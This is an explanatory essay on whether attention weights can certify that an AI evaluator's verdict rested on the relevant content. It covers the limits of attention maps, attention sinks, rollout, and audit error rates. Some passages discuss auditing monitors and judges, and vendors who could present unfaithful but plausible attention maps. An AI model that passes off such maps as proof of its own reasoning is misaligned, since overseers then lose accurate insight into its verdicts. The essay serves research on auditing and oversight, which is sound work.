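# Can attention patterns certify that an AI evaluator considered the right content?

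## What an auditor would be certifying

An AI evaluator is a model that judges content, often another model's output, and returns a verdict such as a score, a label, a preference between two answers, or a flag. Developers use evaluators to compare models, train them, and monitor them in deployment, and usually nobody reads the content a second time. People who rely on a verdict may therefore want proof that it rested on the right part of the input. One proposal is to look for that proof in the evaluator's attention weights. Almost all current language models are transformers, which contain components called attention heads. When a transformer updates its representation of one token (a word or a piece of a word), each head draws on other tokens in shares between 0 and 1, and these shares are the attention weights. An auditor could record them during the run and check whether they fell on the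 passage that mattered. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about how much such a check would explain.

Four kinds of evaluator are in common use. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade or compare, and it often writes some reasoning before its verdict. A reward model gives a response a single number. Training then pushes another model toward responses with high numbers, so that model can learn the reward model's mistakes. A safety monitor reads the outputs or actions of a running system and flags any that look dangerous. A decision model, also sold as a "System One model", is a language model fine-tuned to return probabilities over fixed options without writing any text first.

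Decision models are the newest of these, and they make the auditor's problem plainest. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, describe the format. The model receives a state (the text or data to judge), a question and $K$ options. It reads all of this once, and a final layer turns the internal vector at the last position of the prompt into one number $z_k$ per option. The probability of option $k$ is then

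$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The options can be ordered levels, so a rating from 1 to 5 fits the format. Use has grown quickly since TypeSafe released the first well-known model of this kind, Jev, in September 2026. Technopolis News' *Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup* (2026) reports that TypeSafe handled more than 1.5 billion queries in one week of November, and that decision models made up over a quarter of the traffic on Vercel's large request router in October. Much of that traffic is unrelated to evaluation; sorting support tickets is a typical use. But Rao (2026), in *Decision models like Jev don’t explain their answers*, names judging a chatbot's answers against reference answers as a task that suits them. Rao also notes that the user gets only a value and a probability, with no reasoning trace to explain them.

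Suppose a judge must rate a summary from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy. The source document contains the sentence "Revenue was 4.2 million", but the summary puts revenue at 2.4 million. The relevant content, the part of the input on which a correct verdict should rest, is this pair of figures, and the auditor has to mark it before looking inside the model. If the judge returns a 2, the score is defensible, but the judge might have reached it because of the revenue figure, or because the summary was short and clumsy and such summaries tend to be bad.

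### Four claims inside "considered"

The statement that the judge "considered the right content" could mean any of four things, in rising order of strength:

- *Presence*: the content was in the input that the judge received.
- *Transmission*: information from the content reached the position from which the system reads the verdict.
- *Dependence*: the verdict would change if someone changed the content in a specified way.
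- *Correct weighing*: the content counted for as much in the verdict as the task says it should.

Presence is worth auditing because the right content can be missing from what the judge is given. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that when a judge grades an AI agent's work, the decisive facts may be in files, databases or the state of a screen that the text in front of the judge does not capture. The verdict then relies on the judge's prior assumptions, which are often right, so the failure is hard to see from outside. In one condition of *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), judges checked 300 claims after the experimenters had removed the annotated evidence and left only material written for other claims. Both judges correctly declined to decide on most claims, but a 9-billion-parameter judge still decided 43, of which 27 (63%) matched the reference label,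 and a 27-billion-parameter judge decided 21, of which 17 (81%) matched. A correct verdict is therefore not enough to infer that the judge had the evidence, let alone used it.

Transmission is a claim about the inside of the model. In a decision model, one vector at the last position determines all the probabilities, so whatever the model has extracted from "4.2 million" must leave some trace in that vector to affect the score. But information can reach the vector without being used. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) covers 64 open-weight evaluators (models whose parameters anyone can download) and shows that a judge's verdict can be wrong even when a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, can recover the information needed to get it right. It also reports interventions on internal components, some of which causally influence the verdict. It expressly leaves open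 whether the judge used the recoverable information, which is what an auditor wants to know.

Testing for dependence means comparing two runs of the judge. Let $S = \sum_k k\,p_k$ be the judge's expected score. Suppose we change only the revenue sentence in the source, so that it reads "Revenue was 2.4 million". The summary is now accurate, so $S$ should rise. If it stays near 2, the verdict did not depend on the figure under that change. A different change could give a different result. Replacing 4.2 with 3.9 leaves the summary wrong, so even a good judge's score could stay the same. And if a table further down the source repeats the revenue figure, deleting the sentence may not affect $S$ even though the judge relies heavily on the figure. A claim of dependence is therefore definite only if the auditor names the change.

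If a verdict depends on some content, information from that content must have reached it, so dependence implies presence and transmission, but not correct weighing. For example, if a judge's expected score rises only from 4.1 to 4.3 when the error in a figure is removed, the verdict depends on the figure, but the judge treats the error as minor. A low score doesn't establish correct weighing either, because a judge can easily flag an error for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of how judges check whether documents are up to date, therefore scores judges by the reasons they give.

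### Noticing and weighing

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gives the best reason not to treat noticing a fact as good enough, even though people who have plainly noticed a fact usually let it count for something. Xu tested four current judges on fact-checking with four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting, which is correct when the evidence points materially both ways. The judges received 150 claims labelled conflicting in a public dataset, AVeriTeC, along with the annotators' own evidence, so nothing was missing. The instructions explained at length when to answer "conflicting" and worked through three examples, but the judges still picked a side on between 21.3% and 48.0% of the claims.

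In another condition, each judge had to list the items for and against the claim, then rule with the list in front of it. GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side 27 times, and in 18 of those cases its own list included items supporting the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same in 23 of 33 cases, and the two open-weight judges did so less often, in 27 of 58 and 13 of 37. The median number of opposing items in these cases was two for every judge, so they were not stray mentions.

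Xu also asked the judges, in a fresh context with no mention of any verdict, whether the same evidence was two-sided. GPT-5.6 Terra said it was on 29 of the 44 claims where it had earlier picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 28 of 45. On claims where picking a side was correct, they called the evidence two-sided 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The other two judges failed validity conditions that Xu had set in advance, so their answers tell us little. The two models could therefore recognise the conflict when asked, but as Xu acknowledges, this does not show that they recognised it while producing the verdict.

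The underlying labels have not been fully verified. AVeriTeC reports decent overall agreement between annotators but gives no separate figure for the conflicting class, and Xu began an independent human review but did not complete it. In some of these cases one side's evidence may have been stronger, and the judge may have been right to say so. Even allowing generously for such cases, a check that established only that the judge had registered the counterevidence would have passed many verdicts that the benchmark counts as wrong.

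The same study raises a problem with measuring attention at the verdict position. Xu examined the probabilities that one judge, gpt-oss-120b, assigned to candidate words at that point in its output. The chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and never less than 0.99998. In all 57 cases where this judge wrongly picked a side, "conflicting" was not among the twenty most likely tokens. The judge had already written its reasoning and was copying out a conclusion when it reached the verdict field. For such a judge, attention measured at the verdict may point mostly to the judge's own prose. A decision model is a cleaner subject because it writes no prose.

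### Explanations that look right

An attribution scores each token or passage by how much it supposedly contributed to an output. An attention map, which combines attention weights over heads, layers or positions, is one kind of attribution. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities such a map can have. It is faithful if it reflects what the verdict depended on, and plausible if it agrees with what people consider relevant. A map that highlights "4.2 million" is plausible to anyone who has spotted the error, even if the judge marked the summary down for being short.

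Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) illustrate the danger with an imaginary explanation system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights signal a correct answer, but none of the highlights reflects how the model works. They conclude that neither human approval nor human-annotated answers can measure faithfulness. Auditors are right to mark the relevant content in advance, but scoring an attention map by its overlap with those marks measures plausibility, not faithfulness. In Jacovi and Goldberg's view, the worst case may be a plausible but unfaithful explanation in a setting with legal stakes, such as a court using predictions of reoffending. The concern also applies to newer models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites recent work in which people found language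 models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

Probably no method can produce strictly faithful explanations, since an explanation compresses the process it describes and must misdescribe some of it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose judging faithfulness by degree, perhaps on a particular task or range of inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a workable test of this kind, which is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. By that standard, the map over the revenue figures is at least somewhat faithful if it helps the auditor predict what happens to the score when 4.2 becomes 2.4.

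*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) found that two research fields use the word "attribution" for different things. A corroborative attribution names a source that supports the output, for example because the output follows logically from it. A contributive attribution names a source that influenced the output, and the test is how the output would differ if the model had been trained without that source. The paper defines influence for training data, but an auditor can apply the same idea to a passage in the input by removing the passage instead of retraining the model. Whether a source supports an output doesn't depend on the model. The sentence about 4.2 million supports a low score however the score was produced, but whether it influenced the score depends on the particular judge and input.

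A tool that finds relevant passages can easily be mistaken for one that shows which passages influenced an answer. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to pick out evidence for decision models' outputs. Its stated aim is to find passages relevant to the question, whether or not they influenced the answer. The method often finds the right passage even when the decision is wrong, which is convenient for a human reviewer. An auditor should notice that such a tool may highlight "4.2 million" whether the score is 2 or 5.

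### What a certificate needs

Certifying a claim takes more than ordinary evidence that makes it more likely. The auditor must state the claim and support it with a known error rate, and that rate must hold even if someone wanted the claim to look true. An attention map does not meet any of these requirements by itself.

The claim has to be one of the four above, with the change named if the claim is dependence. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) works out when logs of AI agents can answer a given question. A record $E$ answers a yes-or-no question $D$ if there is a procedure $f$ such that $f(E)$ gives the correct answer to $D$ in every case in scope. No such procedure exists if the same record could arise both when $D$ is true and when $D$ is false. Janssen argues that, for questions about how events relate, the record must include both a typing, which sorts the events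 into the relevant categories, and the relation in question. In one example, one agent reads confidential deal documents and another sends messages to a trading desk, and each act is permitted. Even a tamper-proof log of the two acts cannot show whether information passed between the agents.

For the judge, the typing is the auditor's marking of the revenue figures, and the relation is dependence. The attention log contains a weight from the verdict position to "4.2". If a judge that used the figure and a judge that ignored it could both produce that weight, the log cannot establish whether the verdict depended on the figure. In Janssen's terms, it can only raise a suspicion. Janssen's criterion applies here only by analogy, since it does not cover a model's internal state, and it is only a necessary condition, since a record can be readable and still false. But the analogy seems right on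 the main point, because dependence is a relation between the run that happened and one that did not.

The most useful error rate here is how often the check passes verdicts that did not depend on the content, as a share of all such verdicts. Suppose 900 of 1,000 verdicts depended on the marked figures and 100 did not. If the attention check passes 95% of the first group and 60% of the second, because heads often attend to numbers anyway, it passes 855 sound verdicts and 60 unsound ones. The share of unsound verdicts falls only from 10% before the check to about 6.6% of those that pass. The check would still look excellent in a demonstration, because it rarely fails a sound verdict. Institutions do not always require such error rates. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) examines the New York court system's official record on legal AI and finds repeated calls for error rates and independent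 testing that do not exist, with training mandates, checklists and review duties used instead.

The vendor of a judge has an interest in making it look careful, and so does a developer whose product the judge has just passed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accounts for such interests in its four assurance levels for audits of AI companies. Audits at the two lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to detect deliberate deception, and at the lowest level the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. The upper two levels aim to address deception, but only the highest is meant to hold up against well-resourced parties actively trying to cheat. An attention map that a vendor computes, selects and hands over belongs near the bottom of that scale, even if every number in it is correct.

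### The case for looking inside the model

There is a good, largely practical argument for using attention anyway, which is that it is fast. Cheng and colleagues' method adds 2–7% to the median time a decision takes, while deleting passages one at a time and rerunning the model took 33 to 36 times as long as their method. That wait would be acceptable for a single disputed verdict. But for an evaluator that handles millions of cases a day, the difference may determine whether a check covers every verdict or only a small sample.

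The attention weights also come from the same run that produced the verdict. A deletion test runs the judge on an altered document, and the judge may react to the gap left by the deletion.

An auditor can also examine attention without relying on the judge's own explanation. A decision model gives no explanation, and those from LLM judges often omit what influenced the verdict. The evidence that a judge's internals contain information its output doesn't show is encouraging but inconsistent. In *Opening LLM Judges*, a probe on internal activations clearly beat the judges' own verdicts on pairs of answers built to mislead, but the advantage largely disappeared on tasks with a scoring rubric and no misleading surface features. Rating a summary from 1 to 5 for accuracy is closer to the rubric tasks.

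Certifying attention patterns requires access to the model's attention weights. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside evaluators of frontier models could only send inputs and read outputs as of December 2025. An auditor with only that access would have to get the attention weights from the company under audit.

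## Reading attention weights from an evaluator

Suppose an auditor has the judge's parameters and can rerun the judge on the disputed summary and record its attention weights. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight model, has 36 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,152 sets of weights for each position in the text. The revenue figure may look important or negligible depending on which sets the auditor reads and how they combine them.

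### How a head computes its weights

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. In the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, each head multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the position it is updating with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, and a closer match produces a larger weight. The value carries the information that the head then moves. For position $i$ and token $j$, the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and the head's result $y_i$ are

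$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j.$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the matches from growing with $d$. Taking exponentials and dividing by their sum is the same softmax that turns a decision model's option scores into probabilities, so the weights are positive and sum to 1.

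In a simplified example, one head at the last position of the prompt can attend to only three tokens: the first token of the text, the revenue figure and a filler word. If their scaled matches are 1.95, 0 and 0.69, the exponentials are about 7, 1 and 2, and the weights are 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20.

The sums stop at position $i$ because text-generating models block attention to later tokens. The last position can therefore draw on the whole prompt, but "4.2" can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

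The heads in a layer run in parallel, each with its own matrices. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each head as multiplying its result by one more matrix and adding it to a running total at that position, called the residual stream. A feed-forward layer, a small network that processes each position separately, then adds its output to the same total. In a decision model, the stream at the last position eventually becomes the verdict. The attention weights describe only where a head moves information from, which Elhage and colleagues point out is separable from what information it moves.

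### Which position, which layer, which head

In a decision model, the obvious place to read attention is the last position of the prompt. The right position is easier to mistake in an LLM judge, because a language model's output at each position predicts the next token. A judge that writes the score "2" computes it at the position just before the "2", while attention at the "2" itself helps produce whatever follows the score.

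If the judge reasons first, it may only be copying its conclusion at that position, as one judge in Xu's experiment did. The auditor could instead read the weights from positions in the reasoning, such as those that produced "the revenue figure is wrong". Those weights show where the heads drew information from while the judge wrote that sentence, but the auditor would still need to establish that the verdict depended on the sentence.

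A translation experiment shows how much the choice of position and layer can matter. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, trained a German-to-English model, matched each English word to the German word with the largest attention weight, and compared the matches with a reference alignment. Reading from the position that produced the English word gave an error rate of 47.7% in the best layer. Reading one position later, where the model takes that word as input, gave 29.8%. The average over all layers was about 68% either way. Early layers tended to attend to the German source of the word the model had just taken as input, while later layers tended to attend to the source of the word it was about to produce.

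Kobayashi and colleagues could identify the best layer because they had a reference alignment. An auditor has no such reference for a judge, and picking the layer where the revenue figure stands out would assume that the judge considered the figure, which is what the auditor is trying to check.

Combining heads is no easier. Averaging can hide a head that matters: if one of 32 heads puts 0.60 on the figure and the others put 0.01 each, the average is about 0.03. Taking the maximum can make an unimportant token look important, because at least one of 1,152 heads probably attends to almost any given token. Many heads also seem to do little. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which zeroing over a quarter of the heads preserved accuracy. An auditor could learn a weight for each head from deletion experiments, or use only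 the layers in which the judge forms its rating, but either approach needs evidence beyond the attention record.

The auditor should choose a rule before seeing the attention map, because with this many combinations available, some would highlight the revenue figure even if the judge had ignored it.

### Following information through the layers

Attention weights at the last position also don't show information that arrives indirectly. Suppose the source document comes before the summary in the prompt. When the judge processes the summary's "2.4", a head at that position can attend to the source's "4.2", and the residual stream there can then encode that the two figures disagree. If the last position later attends only to "2.4", the source figure gets almost no weight there, even though the score depends on it.

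Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT, an older transformer that reads text in both directions. They used gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change in each input token would change a vector deeper in the model. After the first layer, a token accounted for a median of 30.6% of the influence on the vector at its own position. This fell to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12, the last. A late-layer attention weight on the position of "4.2" is therefore a weight on a vector that also contains information from other tokens.

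The position labels still carry some information. In the last two layers, the original token remained the largest contributor at about 70% of positions, and a simple learned mapping could identify 93% of the original tokens from the final vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues also found, in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, that attention between tokens changes the intermediate vectors less than researchers had assumed, once the analysis includes the part of each vector that carries over unchanged. How badly mixing distorts a map probably depends on the model and the layer.

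Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Both average the heads in each layer into one table of weights, $W$, and then account for the carried-over vector by using

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which links every position to itself. *Attention rollout* multiplies these tables together across layers. This amounts to multiplying the weights along each path from the last position to an input token and adding up the paths. *Attention flow* treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the most that could flow from one end to the other, so the narrowest link limits each path.

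In a two-layer example, the last position gives the figure a weight of 0.02 in layer 2 and gives the comma after it 0.50. In layer 1, the comma gives the figure 0.60, the figure gives itself 0.20, and the last position gives the figure nothing. Both methods first average the weights with the identity matrix. Rollout then multiplies the weights along each path, which gives 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 through the comma and 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006 for the direct path. The total is 0.081, about four times the figure's raw weight in layer 2. Flow takes the smaller weight on each path, which gives min(0.25, 0.30) + min(0.01, 0.60) = 0.26. The two scores are on different scales, so an auditor can't apply one threshold to both.

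Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb must agree with "key". They replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word marker, measured the change in the probability of the correct answer, and computed the rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores over 2,000 sentences. In the final layer, the average correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw attention in the first layer did almost as well, at 0.69.

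The improvement was much smaller on a pretrained sentiment classifier, where the final-layer correlation with gradient-based scores was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. An auditor who saw only the first result would be much too confident. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also notes that the original evaluation included no benchmark with relevance labels independent of the model under study.

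Flow also scales poorly, because the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length. Doubling the length multiplies the computation by 16, compared with 4 for rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* left flow out of its experiments for this reason.

### What a weight leaves out

A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a tiny vector moves almost nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore proposed measuring $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, where $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value vector after the head's output matrix and the bars denote length. This measure is often called value-weighted attention. Suppose the three tokens in the earlier example have value vectors of length 0.1, 2 and 0.5:

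| Token | Attention weight | Value length | Product | Share of summed products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 19% |
| Revenue figure | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 54% |
| Filler | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 27% |

The figure gets 10% of the attention but accounts for 54% of the summed magnitudes.

Real models show similar reversals. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia and found that separator markers and punctuation had large weights but small weighted vectors. The rank correlation between weight and value vector length was −0.69 for the separator, so the two tended to cancel out, but only −0.06 for ordinary words. Common words also had shorter value vectors, which the weights alone did not show.

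Using vector lengths does not settle which layer to read, though. In the translation experiment, choosing the layer with the largest weighted vectors gave the lowest error, 25.0%, when reading from the position that took the English word as input, but 83.0% when reading from the position that produced the word.

The 54% also ignores direction, because vectors can reinforce or cancel each other. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, account for this with

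$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|f(x_j)\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i, f(x_j)),$$

where $o_i$ is the head's total output. The cosine is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The contributions sum to 1, but individual ones can be negative. If the figure and the filler point the same way and the first token points exactly the opposite way, the output has length 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.23. The figure then contributes 87%, the filler 43% and the first token −30%.

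In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that raw weights explained only 5.5% of the variance in these contributions. Leaving out the first token raised this to 44.9%, and then multiplying the weight by the cosine raised it to 83.4%. They also removed the value vectors of each measure's top-ranked tokens and checked how much worse the model predicted text. In all four models, their measure identified the important tokens better than raw or value-weighted attention. This is good evidence against using raw weights when better measures are available. But these contributions are only to the output of one attention layer, and a token can dominate that output without affecting the verdict.

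Part of the weight pattern may have no effect even on the head's own output. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has more tokens than a value vector has entries, the value vectors are linearly dependent, so some changes to the weights cancel out exactly. If there are at least two more tokens than entries, infinitely many sets of positive weights that sum to 1 generally give the same output. With 4,000 tokens and value vectors of 128 entries, the weights can vary in at least 3,871 independent directions without changing the output.

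The judge's queries and keys determine its attention weights, so it could not necessarily have produced every one of those weights on the same document. But their existence means that a prominent peak may be irrelevant to the computation. When Brunner and colleagues removed the component of the attention weights that cannot affect the output, the peak in BERT's attention to separators in the middle layers disappeared.

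The weights also don't show what the feed-forward layers do. These layers can't fetch information from other positions, but they can change its effect once it arrives. Two judges with identical attention weights could return scores of 2 and 5 if a signal that the revenue figures disagree lowers the score in the first, but the feed-forward layers discard it in the second. Elhage and colleagues omitted feed-forward layers from most of their analysis, partly because they had much less success in understanding them.

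### Attention sinks

The 0.70 weight on the first token in the example is realistic. The first token is often an attention sink, a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention while carrying little relevant information. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, that in Llama and other widely used language models the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. A common explanation is that softmax forces the weights to sum to 1, so a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

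*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured sinks at the last position of texts in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The first token's value vector had a median length between 0.05 and 0.30 times the typical length for the same head, and it pointed slightly away from the other tokens' vectors (median cosine about −0.1 to −0.2).

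Researchers disagree about what these small vectors do. Fu and colleagues regard them as practically inert. In their account, the more attention the first token takes as a sink, the less the head adds to the stream. They report that setting the first token's value vector to zero caused a negligible loss of performance.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that the sink actively suppresses information. The more they shrank its value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the worse the model predicted text. They suggest that many small weights on ordinary tokens add up to an unwanted contribution in a shared direction, which the sink's opposing vector cancels. The two findings may differ mostly in degree, because a model can get slightly worse at predicting text and still perform about as well on tasks.

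Sinks may also carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink in models that process images and text encodes global information that shapes the output. In a text-only judge whose prompts always begin with the same marker, the first token can draw only on itself, so its value vector is the same for every document and can't contain the revenue figure, though a later sink, such as a punctuation mark, could.

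None of these accounts supports treating a large weight on the first token as evidence that the judge neglected the figure. Dropping the first token and rescaling the rest would raise the figure from 10% to 33% in the example, but it would also hide how little some heads contribute. If a head puts 0.99 on the first token and 0.008 on the figure, rescaling gives the figure 80% of the attention even though the head contributes very little.

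Rollout handles sinks particularly badly. If every later position gives 0.70 of its attention to the first token in each layer, rollout moves 35% of the other tokens' remaining score to the first token at each layer. That score stays there because the first token attends only to itself. After ten layers, all the other tokens together would have about 1.3% of the score. Abnar and Zuidema developed rollout on models whose tokens can attend to later ones. They warned that it would be biased toward early tokens in models that block this, and recommended correcting for how many positions can attend to each token.

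Some newer models are designed to avoid sinks, which changes what their weights mean. Fu and colleagues describe two approaches. GPT-OSS adds a learned term to the softmax denominator, so the weights on the actual tokens sum to less than 1. Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, so an auditor needs to record the gate as well as the weights.

A model without a strong attention sink may still neglect parts of a document. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compared two softmax-attention models on texts of 768 tokens. The gated model put less attention on the first token than the other but relied more on the end of the text. An evaluator like that could give too little weight to a revenue figure near the beginning.

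### Getting hold of the weights

Fast attention code normally does not store the weights. FlashAttention, a widely used method, processes the text in blocks and discards each block's weights after using them. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) puts the full table for one 32-head layer at about a gigabyte for 4,000 tokens, and at tens of gigabytes for 16,000 to 32,000. Rollout needs the full table for every layer, but an auditor who needs only the last position can store far less. For Qwen3-8B and a 4,000-token prompt, that is 4,000 weights for each of 1,152 heads, or about 9 megabytes at two bytes per weight.

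Volodichev and colleagues show that summary statistics take far fewer computing resources to collect. FlashAttention keeps the logarithm of each position's softmax denominator, which other code can later use to recompute any chosen weight. Collecting the statistics used by five published detectors of unsupported answers added 16% to Qwen3-8B's running time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. The statistics were also three to four orders of magnitude more accurate than those from stored tables, because the usual code rounds each weight before adding the weights up. An audit record should therefore name the code that produced it.

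For an auditor with their own copy of the judge, storage is thus mainly an engineering problem. Commercial interfaces are a more serious obstacle because they generally return text and sometimes token probabilities, but not attention weights.

Because closed models don't expose their internal signals, Volodichev and colleagues run a small open model, a proxy, over the same context and answer and use the proxy's signals to detect unsupported claims. On two of three benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter proxy outperformed the best of nine LLM judges, so a proxy is useful for checking whether the summary is accurate. But the proxy's attention weights come from its own run, and the commercial judge may have based its score on something else.

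## Testing whether attention explains a prediction

An auditor could have a complete and accurate record of a judge's attention weights and still not know whether they explain its verdict. Researchers began a dispute about this in 2019, using models much simpler than today's evaluators. Most were text classifiers that used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer gives word $t$ a weight $\alpha_t$, and the prediction depends on the weighted average of the vectors:

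$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big).$$

Here $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. This kind of classifier has only one set of attention weights per text, and all the information used in the prediction passes through them, so it looks like a favourable case for reading attention as an explanation.

### Replacing the weights

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and substituting very different weights should change the predictions. They tested whether both held on tasks including classifying film reviews as positive or negative, sorting news articles, detecting diabetes in hospital records and answering questions about a passage.

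They first compared the attention ranking of the words with rankings by gradients and by leave-one-out. Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time and measures the change in output. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. Across the datasets, the average $\tau$ with attention was between 0.08 and 0.47 for gradients and between 0.05 and 0.44 for leave-one-out. A $\tau$ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on about 70% of pairs.

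The LSTM seems to cause much of the disagreement. Like a transformer, it mixes information from the surrounding words into each word's vector. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the average $\tau$ between attention and gradients was between 0.48 and 0.84.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the many unimportant words in a text, whose order is more or less arbitrary, can lower Kendall's $\tau$. But the same noise should affect the comparison between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, avoided the problem by counting how many words a reader would have to check, in order of attention, before reaching the most influential one. On one of their tasks, ordinary attention did not focus on the words the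 model relied on. Training the attention to match words that human annotators had marked largely corrected this and also improved accuracy. How well attention tracks influence therefore depends partly on training, and can differ between two models with the same design.

In their other test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights among each text's words 100 times. In many texts the prediction barely changed, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, they found weights with a divergence close to that maximum.

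In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 in both cases. In the formula, if $\theta \cdot h_t$ is about −4.6 at both words, any split of the attention between them gives $\sigma(-4.6) \approx 0.01$. The product can be that low at "was" because the LSTM has already mixed information about the reviewer's opinion into the vectors across the sentence.

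Positive diabetes cases were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed those predictions a lot, and alternative weights were hard to find, probably because a few words in the record clearly indicate the disease.

Jain and Wallace concluded that a heatmap cannot show that a model made a prediction *because* it attended to the highlighted words. They also conceded that a prediction may have several good explanations, and that a trained attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights they had found. Their results are strong evidence against treating a heatmap as the only possible explanation, but weaker evidence that it explains nothing.

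### Removing what the model attended to

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention. They tested only whether vectors with larger attention weights mattered more to the output, regardless of how those vectors were produced. Their classifiers assigned one of five or ten labels to questions from Yahoo Answers and to reviews of films, businesses and products. In the main design, the last attention layer weighted whole sentences, usually ten or fewer. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and reran the final layer.

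Removing the most attended sentence usually changed the output more than removing a random one, and when it didn't, the two sentences' attention weights tended to be close. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the effects of removing each sentence were often almost the same. In 84–90% of texts, neither removal changed the predicted label, probably in part because the texts repeat information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

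They also removed items in order of attention until the label changed, and compared this with removing them in order of gradient. For every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Often the label changed only after most of the items had been removed. Models with no such encoder needed far fewer removals, and for them the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

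These results suggest that the top of an attention ranking is some evidence of what mattered, but it is neither a complete nor a minimal list of what the decision needed. However, Serrano and Smith acknowledge that counting label changes is a coarse measure. For example, a judge's probability of a 2 could fall from 0.9 to 0.5 without changing the rating. An auditor of a decision model can instead use the expected score $S$, which would register the drop.

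### An explanation or the explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights by hand, separately for each text, and left the rest of the model unchanged. But a model's attention layer is trained together with its other parts, and the experiment didn't show that any trained model would produce the new weights. Finding such weights was also very easy, because an average review in the film dataset has 179 tokens, which gives 179 weights to adjust and only one probability to preserve.

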